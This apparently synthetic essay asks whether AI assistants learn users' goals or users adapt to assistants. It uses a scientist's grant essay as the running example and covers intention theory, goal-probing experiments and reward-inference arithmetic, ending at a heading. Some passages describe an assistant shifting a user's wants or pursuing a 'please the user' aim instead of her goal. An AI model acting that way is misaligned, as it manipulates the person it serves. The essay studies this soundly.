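# Whether AI assistants learn a person's goals or people adapt their goals to assistants

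## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants are programs that write, advise and carry out tasks on request. Each is built around a language model, software that produces text in reply to text. Someone who uses the same assistant for months may find that its responses increasingly match what they want. They correct it less, accept its work sooner and keep making the same sort of request. The model may have learned what the person wants, which is the natural explanation. The person may instead have come to want what the model can readily deliver, or the exchange may have produced a goal that did not exist when it began. All three can look the same to an outside observer.

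Suppose a biologist, Ines, is applying for a grant, and she asks an assistant to write the two-page essay the funder wants on why her research matters. She already has a rough idea of the essay, which would start with an experiment that failed in her second year and build to the question it left her with. The assistant's draft instead opens with the scale of the disease she studies, sets out the project's aims and closes with its likely benefits. The essay is good, but it isn't quite what she had in mind. The deadline is midnight, so she changes a few words and submits it. Two months later, when she applies to another funder, she asks for an essay like the last one, with the problem first, and accepts the result without changes.

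Perhaps the model learned Ines's goal. On that reading, she wanted a fundable essay from the start, the failed experiment was her first idea for one, and the assistant's draft served that goal better than her own plan would have. Her later request would then only state it explicitly.

Alternatively, Ines adapted to the model. She liked her own idea better, but getting it would have taken an evening of corrections, and the assistant's kind of essay arrived in seconds. By the next application she had stopped asking for her own kind, and perhaps stopped wanting it. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can begin. A person asks for a draft, the system fills in the structure, tone and content, and the result becomes the reference point for whatever the person thinks of next. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of design principles for AI agents (assistants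 that act for a person, for instance by booking or buying), gives an example outside writing. A company payment account is unavailable, and a user lets the agent charge a personal card, just this once. The agent proposes the card again, and the user keeps accepting for convenience, until paying the company's expenses and claiming the money back becomes routine. Anyone who looked only at the payment records would conclude that this user likes paying by personal card.

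Ines may also have had no definite goal for the model to learn or for her to give up. She had a bad memory and a deadline, and the draft gave her something to react to. In that case, her wish for a problem-first essay formed during the exchange. Jo and colleagues see a split between research fields on whether intent exists beforehand. Machine-learning work on alignment tends to treat a user's intent as "latent but stable", already there for the system to recover, while researchers in human-computer interaction treat it as something people construct by reflecting and comparing. Both could be right, about different people or about the same person at different times. Goals that have not yet formed are a problem for any method of finding out what someone intends.

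All of these explanations fit the same log of requests, drafts and acceptances, and more than one can be true. Ines may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a colleague on a funding panel telling her that nobody reads past the first paragraph. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying human-AI interaction over long periods, notes that people's higher-level goals can shift over months as they age and as their personalities and circumstances change, whereas models are commonly trained and evaluated as if preferences stayed fixed.

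### Preference, goal and intention

In everyday speech, each of these words can mean "what she wants". In Ines's case they refer to different things, and one can change without the others changing.

A preference is a disposition to choose or rank one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the basic form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", so a preference always compares options and always belongs to somebody. Because preferences are comparative, it is risky to infer them from what a person accepts. When Ines submitted the draft, she chose it over several more hours of work. The essay she had in mind was not on offer, so an observer can't tell from her choice how she ranks the two kinds of essay. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not adopted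 this definition, under which Ines would prefer whatever she last picked and the question about her would disappear.

Preferences can also have gaps. Ines may never have compared the two essays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps by how a person could fill them. A gap is uniquely resolvable if there is one ranking she would arrive at through reflection or better information, and a model could in principle discover that ranking before she does. It is multiply resolvable if several rankings are open to her and nothing yet determines which one she will reach. In that case, whichever draft she receives may help determine her ranking, so the model would not have learned her preference, however well it predicts her afterwards. Some gaps may never close because a person cannot weigh the options against each other, such as telling her own story and having a better chance of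 the money.

Ines would prefer either essay mostly because of what she wants it for. A goal is a represented future state that a person or system acts to bring about. (Philosophers dispute whether a language model can have goals or intentions at all.) Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, take a very similar definition from psychology, "mental representations of desired future states", and stress that goals come in levels. Asking why someone has a goal leads to a higher-level goal, and asking how they will achieve it leads to a lower-level one. Ines wants to finish the essay to win the grant, and she wants to win the grant to build a career on her own questions.

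Goals at different levels can conflict. The problem-first essay finishes Ines's task for the evening, and it may well help her win the grant. But if her career depends on panels remembering her as the person with the strange question about the failed experiment, an essay that resembles every other applicant's works against her career even as it helps her application. So nobody can check the claim that a model has learned her goals without knowing which level it refers to.

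Users don't tell the assistant most of the goals on the ladder. Ines asked for an essay and left out her career plans. Molinaro and colleagues point out that people leave many goals unexpressed and discover some of them only through action and reflection. Developers try to allow for this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith separate a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. They add background desiderata, which are implicit standards that a response should meet and that the user might not mention even if asked about their goals. In one of their examples, someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would go too far. Ines's unmentioned standards might include not overstating her results, and she might notice that standard only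 when a draft broke it.

An intention is a goal someone has committed to, which settles what to do and constrains later planning. This definition draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. On his view, even a person's strongest desire is not enough to make an intention. Ines might love to run her own institute, but she has done nothing about it and plans nothing around it. She does intend to apply for the grant. She has kept the evening free and asked a colleague for a letter, and she does not keep reconsidering whether to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), this reluctance to reconsider is part of an intention's purpose, because it lets people coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

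Plans of this sort are partial. Ines's plan included an essay but left its opening mostly undecided, and the assistant filled it in. There is nothing sinister in that, since filling in the details of a plan is most of what any helper does. But between the applications, Ines went from putting up with a problem-first essay on the first evening to planning on one two months later.

Her intention could have changed in this way while everything above it stayed the same. Bratman holds that someone who intends an end, and believes that achieving it requires intending a certain means, should either intend the means or drop the end. If Ines came to believe that panels fund only problem-first essays, she would have a reason to plan on writing them, without any change in her liking for the other kind or her goal of winning the grant. An assistant could bring that about just by changing what she believes,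 whether or not the new belief is true.

### How a language model is made and adjusted

Anyone who claims that "the model learned" something about Ines has to say where that learning is stored. A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and "the model" here means those weights. Only some ways of adjusting an assistant change the weights.

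Developers begin with pretraining. They run enormous quantities of text through the network, and whenever it predicts the text badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which contains a lot of information about how people write grant essays but almost none about Ines, unless she has published a lot.

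Post-training then turns the base model into something usable. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training adjusts the weights to make outputs like the ones they favoured more likely. If these people, who don't include Ines, liked tidy essays that open with the problem, the assistant will tend to write that kind of essay for her by default.

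The prompt is the text the model receives at the moment of use, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the developer. A different prompt produces a different essay from the same weights, so when Ines asks for the problem first, she changes the output a good deal without changing the model.

In the usual design, stored memory is a way of writing part of the prompt automatically, though it looks like learning and many users probably think it is. *MAPLE* (2026) proposes an architecture in which software keeps a record of each user's preferences outside the model. The software retrieves those preferences and loads them into the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once, with an instruction to adapt the response. For Ines, the record might include a line saying that she prefers essays that open with the problem. If that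 line is deleted, the assistant goes back to its default unless she asks for that opening herself. If the software inferred the line from her accepting one such opening shortly before midnight, it has recorded her tiredness as a preference and will apply that preference to every later draft.

Fine-tuning does change the weights. It trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as everything Ines has ever written. The result is a different model, which contains no line about essay openings that someone could find and delete. Developers also fine-tune models for all users after release, so the model used for Ines's second essay may differ from the one used for her first for reasons unrelated to her.

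Personalisation means making any of these changes for one user, whether through text in the prompt or through training the weights. In the simplest version of the case, with no memory, fine-tuning or update in between, the model is the same on both occasions and only Ines's request has changed. She may have adapted her goals, or she may have got better at describing an essay she had wanted all along.

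### Intent alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the right aims, and people disagree about which aims those are. The narrowest common version is intent alignment, which means that a system tries to do what its principal, the person it acts for, wants it to do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it in nearly those words on the podcast AXRP (2021), as "trying to do what we want it to do". Commercial assistants usually have more than one principal. Askell and Carlsmith count Anthropic, the businesses that build products on its models, and the users of those products. Ines's case is simpler if she is the only principal.

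The definition depends on what the assistant is trying to do, so two assistants could give Ines the same draft, word for word, on the night of the deadline, and only one of them be intent-aligned. An assistant that writes a problem-first essay because that is its best estimate of what she wants is intent-aligned, even if she wanted the other kind and the estimate was a mistake. An assistant is not intent-aligned if it writes that essay because such essays earned high ratings in training, and would go on writing it despite clear evidence that she disliked it.

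A system aligned to values in general, unlike one aligned to a person's intent, should aim at what is good, or at what people broadly value, whoever is asking. Suppose Ines asks the assistant to make her preliminary results sound firmer than they are. A purely intent-aligned assistant would do it, while one aligned to widely shared values would refuse or at least object. Conversely, a system that steered Ines, against her wishes, towards a research topic with larger benefits for the world might be well aligned to values in general but would fail her as a principal.

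The definition of intent alignment takes the principal's wants as given, regardless of how she came to have them. This is a serious weakness in a case like Ines's. If months of problem-first drafts have left her wanting problem-first essays, an assistant that now tries to write them because she wants them fully meets the definition. It would also have fully met the definition if it had spent those months learning to write about the failed experiment. A model aligned to one particular person would face this problem constantly, because it keeps influencing the person whose wants it is meant to serve.

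### The order of judgement

To judge what happened to Ines, someone first needs a standard for what counts as a model holding her intention, beyond carrying enough information to describe it. Then they need to find out what she intends, preferably before she sees any draft. It makes sense to put her goals into a model, and to test whether the model has them, only after these two steps. The test should rely on something other than her own satisfaction.

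The next question is whether Ines has changed only what she asks for or has changed what she wants, which is a preference shift. If her preferences have shifted, attribution means working out how much of the shift would have happened without the assistant. The rest is the induced shift. The last question is whether the induced shift is acceptable, and its size does not settle that. Ines might welcome a large induced shift that made her a clearer writer and resent a small one that happened without her noticing.

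Errors made early in this order carry through to the later steps. If the record of what Ines intends comes from a questionnaire she filled in after reading the draft, even a perfect match between a model's output and that record is no evidence that the model learned anything from her.

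## Deciding what counts as a model holding an intention

People who say that an assistant "has" Ines's goal can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

The least demanding claim is that the model represents Ines's goal, meaning that it has enough information about what she wants to predict or describe it. An observer could check this by showing the model pairs of essay openings that neither it nor Ines has seen, then comparing its guesses with her choices. A rival applicant who had read all her old essays might guess just as well without wanting her to win, so accurate guesses wouldn't show that the model shares her goal.

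A model holds Ines's goal if it is disposed to act to achieve that goal as circumstances change, so testing for this requires changing the circumstances. For example, Ines might word her request differently, the funder might halve the page limit, or the story of the failed experiment might need a detail she never mentioned. An assistant that holds her goal keeps working towards the essay she wants and asks for the missing detail. An assistant that fails to do so may hold the goal but lack the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goals from skill by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities. It first infers those capabilities from the model's performance on subtasks.

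The most demanding claim is that the model owns the goal rather than just carrying out somebody else's. It is hard to say what observation would settle this. One test is to delete the prompt and the memory record and see whether the model still pursues the essay. But a model fine-tuned on Ines's writing might pass only because training put the tendency into its weights, and a sceptic could still credit the goal to whoever trained it. It would be better evidence if the model took up the goal unprompted, fitted other plans around it and treated falling short as its own failure. Some philosophers think no behaviour would be enough.

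Someone can serve a goal without owning it. A solicitor can fight hard for a client's inheritance without personally wanting the client to be rich. An observer needs to know whether the model represents Ines's goal to judge whether it learned what she wants. Relying on the model also requires knowing whether it holds that goal.

### Evidence that models represent goals

Training gives language models a lot of practice at working out what writers want. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes training text as the work of people who form intentions from their beliefs and desires, then write. The model receives only the writing, but most documents are fairly consistent internally, so a model that infers what the writer believes and wants will predict the next word better.

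Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one type of author, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. The network had inferred the type of author from the text, and this inference affected what it wrote.

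Alec Radford and colleagues found something similar in real text in a 2017 experiment, which Andreas also describes. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer meant to praise or to complain, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was favourable. Fixing the unit at either extreme controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

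None of this makes the network an agent, and Andreas does not claim it does. The encyclopedia network has no coherent beliefs across articles and can imitate any of its authors. Andreas also suggests that a system's beliefs can be told apart from its desires because beliefs share a lot of information with what the system has observed, whereas desires are independent of those observations but share a lot of information with its actions. By that test, whatever an assistant learns from Ines's messages about her wishes is a belief about Ines, even if it shapes every sentence of the draft.

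### Evidence that models plan

A model could also carry information about a goal without using it. Researchers have looked for evidence that models use such information when writing rhyming verse, where a writer has to prepare for the last word of a line before reaching it. In a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku received a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the second line with "habit" more often and changed the words leading up to it.

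That evidence consisted of a few examples from one closed model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tried a simpler method on 23 open models. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme sound, then took the difference between that average and the average for another sound. They added a multiple of that difference at a single point near the end of a first line. Except in the weakest rhymers, the second line then ended in the new sound about as often as the model normally rhymed at all. For example, a couplet about a bird's wing that had ended on "sing" now ended on "golden light".

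The middle of the line had changed as well. Maar and colleagues showed this by removing the first line and the final word, then having the model complete what was left. With no rhyme to match, the model still tended to end the line with the new sound, so the earlier words must have been setting up that ending.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives a reason for caution, because it shows that information can be present at a point in a model where the model does not use it. Ma and Rui used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information off a model's internal activity. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B but did almost nothing in every other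 model, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line.

The same could be true of Ines's assistant. A probe might show that its internal activity distinguishes her kind of essay from the usual kind, and the assistant might still write the usual kind. Rhymes are also small goals, only a few words away. The experiments show that models can prepare for a goal they represent, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could do so for something like Ines's career.

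### Evidence that models hold goals

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a goal over a longer stretch of behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text descriptions of whole grids containing walls and had it move one step at a time to a goal square. The model chose worse moves on larger and more crowded grids, as a system with limited skill would. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the finish, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

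Then the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. An assistant's habit of opening with the problem might work the same way. Ines asks for the failed experiment, and the assistant represents her request correctly, but the draft still drifts towards the scale of the disease.

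Probes of the agent's internal activity recovered a blurry map that placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. About 58% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct if the map had been accurate. Those mistakes suggest that the agent was wrong about the layout, so they don't count against its having the goal. But Arghal and colleagues could not show that the map produces the behaviour. The agent's choices did not change when they altered single layers at the points where they had read the map. They saw an effect only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain other points.

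Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a similarly divided verdict on philosophical grounds. They argue that language models meet the conditions philosophers have set for representation, such as having internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the system does. Desire also requires a disposition to act. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition is very close to holding a goal in the sense used here.

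Coding agents look like good candidates for holding intentions because they split a task into parts, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The goals come from a user's prompt. Agents start each session with no memory of the last, although this is less true now that software can store records of a user. And an agent's behaviour reflects its pretraining, its fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order among them.

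Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They offer two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goals. In that case Ines worked with one agent on her first application and another on her second, and the later agent could have her goal only if she or the memory software supplied it again. The second is that one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. The model would then have a goal, but it would not be Ines's. A system that aimed to please her could go on producing problem-first essays for as long as she accepted them. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence on dispositions is still inconclusive.

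### Bratman's marks of intention

An intention is more than a disposition. For Bratman, it involves commitment, resists reconsideration and constrains further plans. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows Bratman, adds that agents track whether their attempts succeed and need not intend every side effect they expect.

Language models do worst on commitment. *Intention-like representations in language models?*, by the philosopher Iwan Williams, compares their internal representations with human intentions, and he explains the comparison in the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. His two candidates are the representation of "rabbit" and the function vector, a pattern of activity that stands for a task. After a few pairs such as rich and poor, a model forms a pattern for "give the opposite". When researchers insert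 that pattern while the model processes the single word "common", it outputs "rare". Both candidates seem to direct what the model does, as an intention would, whereas a belief describes how things are. Even this is a little uncertain, because the same patterns can be active while the model is still processing its prompt and has nothing to direct yet.

But when the carrot line ends, "rabbit" is active alongside "habit" and "grab it", and all of them influence the words that follow. The model then samples each word from a probability distribution, so another run may end differently. Williams concludes that such a model is biased towards an outcome without having committed to it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also questions whether chatbots make commitments. A commitment makes an agent ignore some options, possibly including the best one. Chatbots learn through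 reinforcement to make approximately optimal choices, and it is unclear whether this involves committing to anything.

Both arguments concern what happens inside the network, but an assistant may instead make its decisions in the text it writes. Once it writes an opening sentence, that sentence becomes part of the text it responds to. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents often write out a plan and then follow it. If the assistant writes an outline that starts with the failed experiment, the outline can partly serve as a commitment, much as a written list can for a person, even if nothing in the network had determined the opening beforehand.

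Stability is harder to score because Ines wants only some of it. If she has asked for the failed experiment first and later asks for something "more compelling", the assistant should keep the experiment. If she changes her mind about the experiment, the assistant should drop it immediately. Ines can benefit from not reconsidering her own intentions, but an assistant should hold to its intentions only through changes in wording and context, which today's models are sensitive to.

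The verse experiments best match the idea that an intention constrains further plans, since the planned rhyme limits the words that lead up to it. Williams also sees something like a link from ends to means, because a representation of the need for a rhyme activates particular rhyming words. An assistant that intended to open with the failed experiment would need to find out what went wrong in it, and would cut something else when space ran short. It might also expect some panel members to think less of Ines for the failure. If that is only an expected side effect, the assistant will not make the failure sound worse when the panel seems unbothered.

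*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) doubted that models had sustained, nested intentions, like those of a lecturer who means to teach a subject and, as part of that, to explain one objection. It allowed them only fleeting coordination within a session. Coding agents have made that view look too pessimistic about single sessions, but its doubt that intentions last between sessions still has some force. Williams calls his own result mixed and suspects that whether models have intentions may have no clear yes or no answer.

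### Whether the intentions are only attributed

The argument so far assumes that a model's internal states are about things, such as rhymes, squares or Ines. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that they are about things only because people interpret them that way. A thermometer's reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but it means nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. Keshet calls this derived intentionality ("intentionality" is the philosophers' term for being about something). When a person sees a dog in the yard and thinks there is a dog there, her thought has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her.

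Keshet writes mainly about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can make commitments. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own. Language models turn text into probabilities and sample from them, and he argues that this process involves neither. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, but it can't reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding on itself. He thinks the same is true of models that write out their reasoning first, because the same process produces the reasoning.

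One reply comes from Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is a fruitful way to predict it. Keshet answers that this describes how people predict the system and leaves open whether anything means something to the system. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, have a better reply. Keshet objects that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough, but a causal role also includes what happens between input and output, and the steering experiments are evidence about that. Goldstein and Levinstein add that training a model to predict words does not prevent it from representing the world, since representing the world may be a good way to predict words.

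The main question is whether a state can do everything an intention does and still mean nothing to the system that has it. Keshet thinks it can. If he is right, no experiment of the kind described here could show that a model owns a goal. In discussing whether models can intend their words to refer to things, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) warns against holding models to a higher standard than ordinary speakers such as children. Children may well meet Keshet's standard. Either way, his argument doesn't affect whether a model represents or holds a goal, because a model whose goals are all derived can still succeed or fail at writing the essay Ines wanted.

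In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object to the method of finding a direction or circuit inside a network and matching it to an everyday category such as belief or intention. They think such matches are too fragile to answer the questions people care about, and they want the study of models grounded in behaviour. Ma and Rui's result supports part of this argument, since researchers using a probe alone would have credited several models with a plan they did not use at the line break.

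But behaviour alone can mislead too. As Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with different goals may behave well while doing so serves those goals. In their experiment, the decoded map changed how the agent's wrong moves were interpreted. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for belief that combine internal and behavioural evidence: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The same approach would suit goals. Before saying that an assistant holds Ines's goal, an observer would want evidence that an internal state tracks what she wants, that altering this state changes the drafts, and that the drafts keep serving her goal when circumstances change.

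### Goals that refer to the person who has them

Even if an assistant could hold any goal a developer gave it, some of Ines's goals would change meaning when copied into it. She wants the disease cured, and a model with a copy of that goal would aim at the same outcome. She also wants to be healthy and to be admired by her readers. Put literally, these are the goals "that I be healthy" and "that I be admired", and in a model "I" would refer to the model instead of Ines.

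If Ines's goal is to be admired by a panel, she succeeds when the panel admires her. A model with exactly the same goal, to be admired by the panel, succeeds when the panel admires the model, perhaps for an essay it wrote. Ines and the model share a goal in one sense, but different outcomes satisfy each of them. Anyone who proposes to copy a person's values into a model has to deal with this difference.

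Two philosophers showed in 1979 why the "I" matters. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he realised that he was the shopper and came to believe "I am making a mess". In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about their world that does not depend on who is thinking it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other on the coldest and throws thunderbolts, and neither knows which he is. Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and he extends the idea to desire. On this view, Ines's goal is to have the property of being admired, and a model with the same goal would want to be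 admired itself.

The simplest repair is to replace "I" with a name, so that the model's goal is "that Ines be admired". The goal then refers to the right person, but it stays as it was when the model copied it. If Ines stops caring about admiration, the model will keep seeking it for her.

The alternative is a goal that points to the principal, such as "that the person I act for gets what she wants". This goal also contains an "I", but here the word correctly refers to the model, and the goal picks out Ines as the person the model acts for. When her wants change, what the model aims at changes too. This happens even when the assistant itself changed her wants, which is the weakness of intent alignment described earlier.

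A pointing goal can also fail as Perry's shopping trip did. The assistant may have a detailed record of what Ines wants but not recognize that she is the person typing, or it may mistake her sister, who has borrowed the laptop, for her. More facts about Ines will not help, because the assistant needs to identify the person it is acting for now.

Some first-person goals require the person to do the work. Ines may want to write the essay herself, or to become a clearer writer. A model with the goal "that Ines's essay be written" could write it in seconds, and she would achieve neither goal. Referring to Ines in the model's goal helps only if the assistant understands everything she wants, including who should write the essay.

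### Desire and moral status

If a model had desires, people might have obligations to it as well as to the person it serves. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this as one reason to care whether models have desires. On one important account, a being can be harmed if it has desires that may go unsatisfied. They add that being harmed may also require something more, such as full consciousness.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). They combine leading theories of mental states with leading theories of wellbeing and argue that many of the combinations imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them. They conclude only that there is a significant probability that some systems have it. They also argue that a system could have wellbeing without being conscious, which anyone who thinks that only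 conscious beings can be harmed will reject. Their argument also requires the systems to have desires, and in a later paper Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for that inconclusive. Keshet's argument does not settle whether AI systems can be harmed, because a being can be harmed without being responsible for anything, as infants can.

If desires matter morally, the kind of goal a developer gives a model matters too. Suppose Ines stops caring about admiration. A model that wants her to be admired would then have a desire that she no longer has any reason to satisfy, while a model that wants her to get what she wants would lose nothing.

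## Finding out what a person intends

An observer can try to find out what a person intends by watching what they choose or by asking them. Choices also depend on the options available and how late it is, while answers depend on how the question is worded and whether the person knows what they intend.

Most of the formal work on inferring goals by watching people belongs to inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical score, called a reward, and learns to act in ways that raise it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's actions and infers the reward that would explain them. Applied to Ines, it would look for the goal that best explains which drafts she has accepted and rejected.

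### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two problems with building an assistant this way. The first is that the robot may copy a person's goal as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The second is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

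Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human sees the numbers that determine how much each outcome is worth. The robot knows only how probable each possible set of numbers is. Both players then act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, calculated from the human's numbers. The robot is therefore trying to raise a score it can't calculate until it learns more about the human.

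That gives the robot a reason to ask questions. Suppose the right essay is worth 1 to Ines, the wrong one is worth nothing, and answering a question reduces that value by 0.1 because of the effort. If the assistant thinks two kinds of essay are equally likely to be right, it can expect 0.5 from guessing and 0.9 from asking first, so it asks, although nobody programmed it to. Once it is 95% sure, guessing is worth 0.95 and it stops asking.

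The human has a reason to teach, too. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total value of about 47. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. So a person who knows that an assistant is learning from her may choose something other than what she likes best, and an assistant that assumes each choice is her favorite will misjudge what she wants.

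Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, using 500 randomly drawn sets of rewards. The robot learned the rewards better from demonstrations designed to inform it than from demonstrations that just collected as much reward as possible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger versions of the game solvable and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, though the simulated humans still taught the robot.

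The game assumes that the human knows her own reward from the start, and Jo and colleagues object that real users might not. It also assumes that the reward never changes, so it can't represent someone who adapts her goals. That matters at least as much for Ines. If Ines came to want problem-first essays, the robot would treat her new choices as more evidence of what she had wanted all along.

### How adaptation gets read as preference

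A small example shows how the inference works and where it goes wrong. An assistant is trying to infer whether Ines wants essays that open with the problem or with the project's aims, and it initially assigns each a 50% probability. Whenever she needs an essay, it offers one of each kind and she picks one.

Ines is a noisy chooser, meaning she usually picks the option she likes better but sometimes doesn't. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use the standard rule for this, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), where e is about 2.72 and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 1, and an essay's reward is 1 when it matches her goal and 0 when it doesn't, she picks a matching essay over a non-matching one with probability e/(1+e), or about 73%.

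Now she picks the problem-first essay. She is e (about 2.72) times as likely to make that choice if she has the problem-first goal as if she has the other one, so the assistant's probability that she has the problem-first goal rises from 50% to 73%. A second such choice raises it to 88%. After a third, the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, and the probability is 95%.

But Ines wanted to open with the failed experiment, which the assistant never offered. Suppose that, to someone with her goal, an essay that opens this way is worth 2, a problem-first essay is worth 1 as a substitute, and an aims-first essay is worth 0. If the assistant offers only the last two, she picks the problem-first essay 73% of the time, just as someone who wanted a problem-first essay would. If the assistant adds her goal to its list and starts with all three goals equally likely, three problem-first choices nearly rule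 out the aims-first goal but leave the other two tied, and even three thousand such choices would not break the tie.

The problem gets worse if the assistant wrongly believes that opening with the failed experiment was one of the options, because it then interprets each choice as a decision against that opening.

| What the assistant assumes | Wants problem first | Wants aims first | Wants failed experiment first |
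|---|---|---|---|
| Only two goals are possible | 95% | 5% | not considered |
| Three goals are possible, and the failed experiment was not on offer | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Three goals are possible, and the failed experiment was on offer | 89% | 4% | 7% |

Ines makes the same three choices in every row. Software could easily make the mistake in the last row, because she could have typed a request for the failed experiment at any time, and the log does not show that getting a decent version would have taken her all evening.

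In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice a cheaper packet with more in it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In their simulations, many mistakes about which options the person had did no harm on average. The worst errors came when the robot wrongly assumed that the person's best option was available and also didn't know about some options the person did have. In the extreme case, the robot moved towards the opposite of what the person wanted.

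An assistant might be able to notice that its list of goals is too short. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm estimate β along with the goal. When someone pushed the arm to keep a cup near the table, and none of the robot's listed goals involved distance from the table, the pushes looked almost random under all of them. The estimate of β fell, which served as a warning. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a goal when the listed ones explain the person's behaviour fairly well, as in Ines's case, where her choices fit the problem-first goal perfectly.

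More varied choices would help. If the assistant had included the failed experiment among the options once and she had picked it, the odds between the two tied goals would have gone from even to about three to one in favour of the right one. But an assistant that considers only two goals has no reason to try this. It is 95% sure, so by the earlier arithmetic it has also stopped asking.

### What behaviour cannot settle

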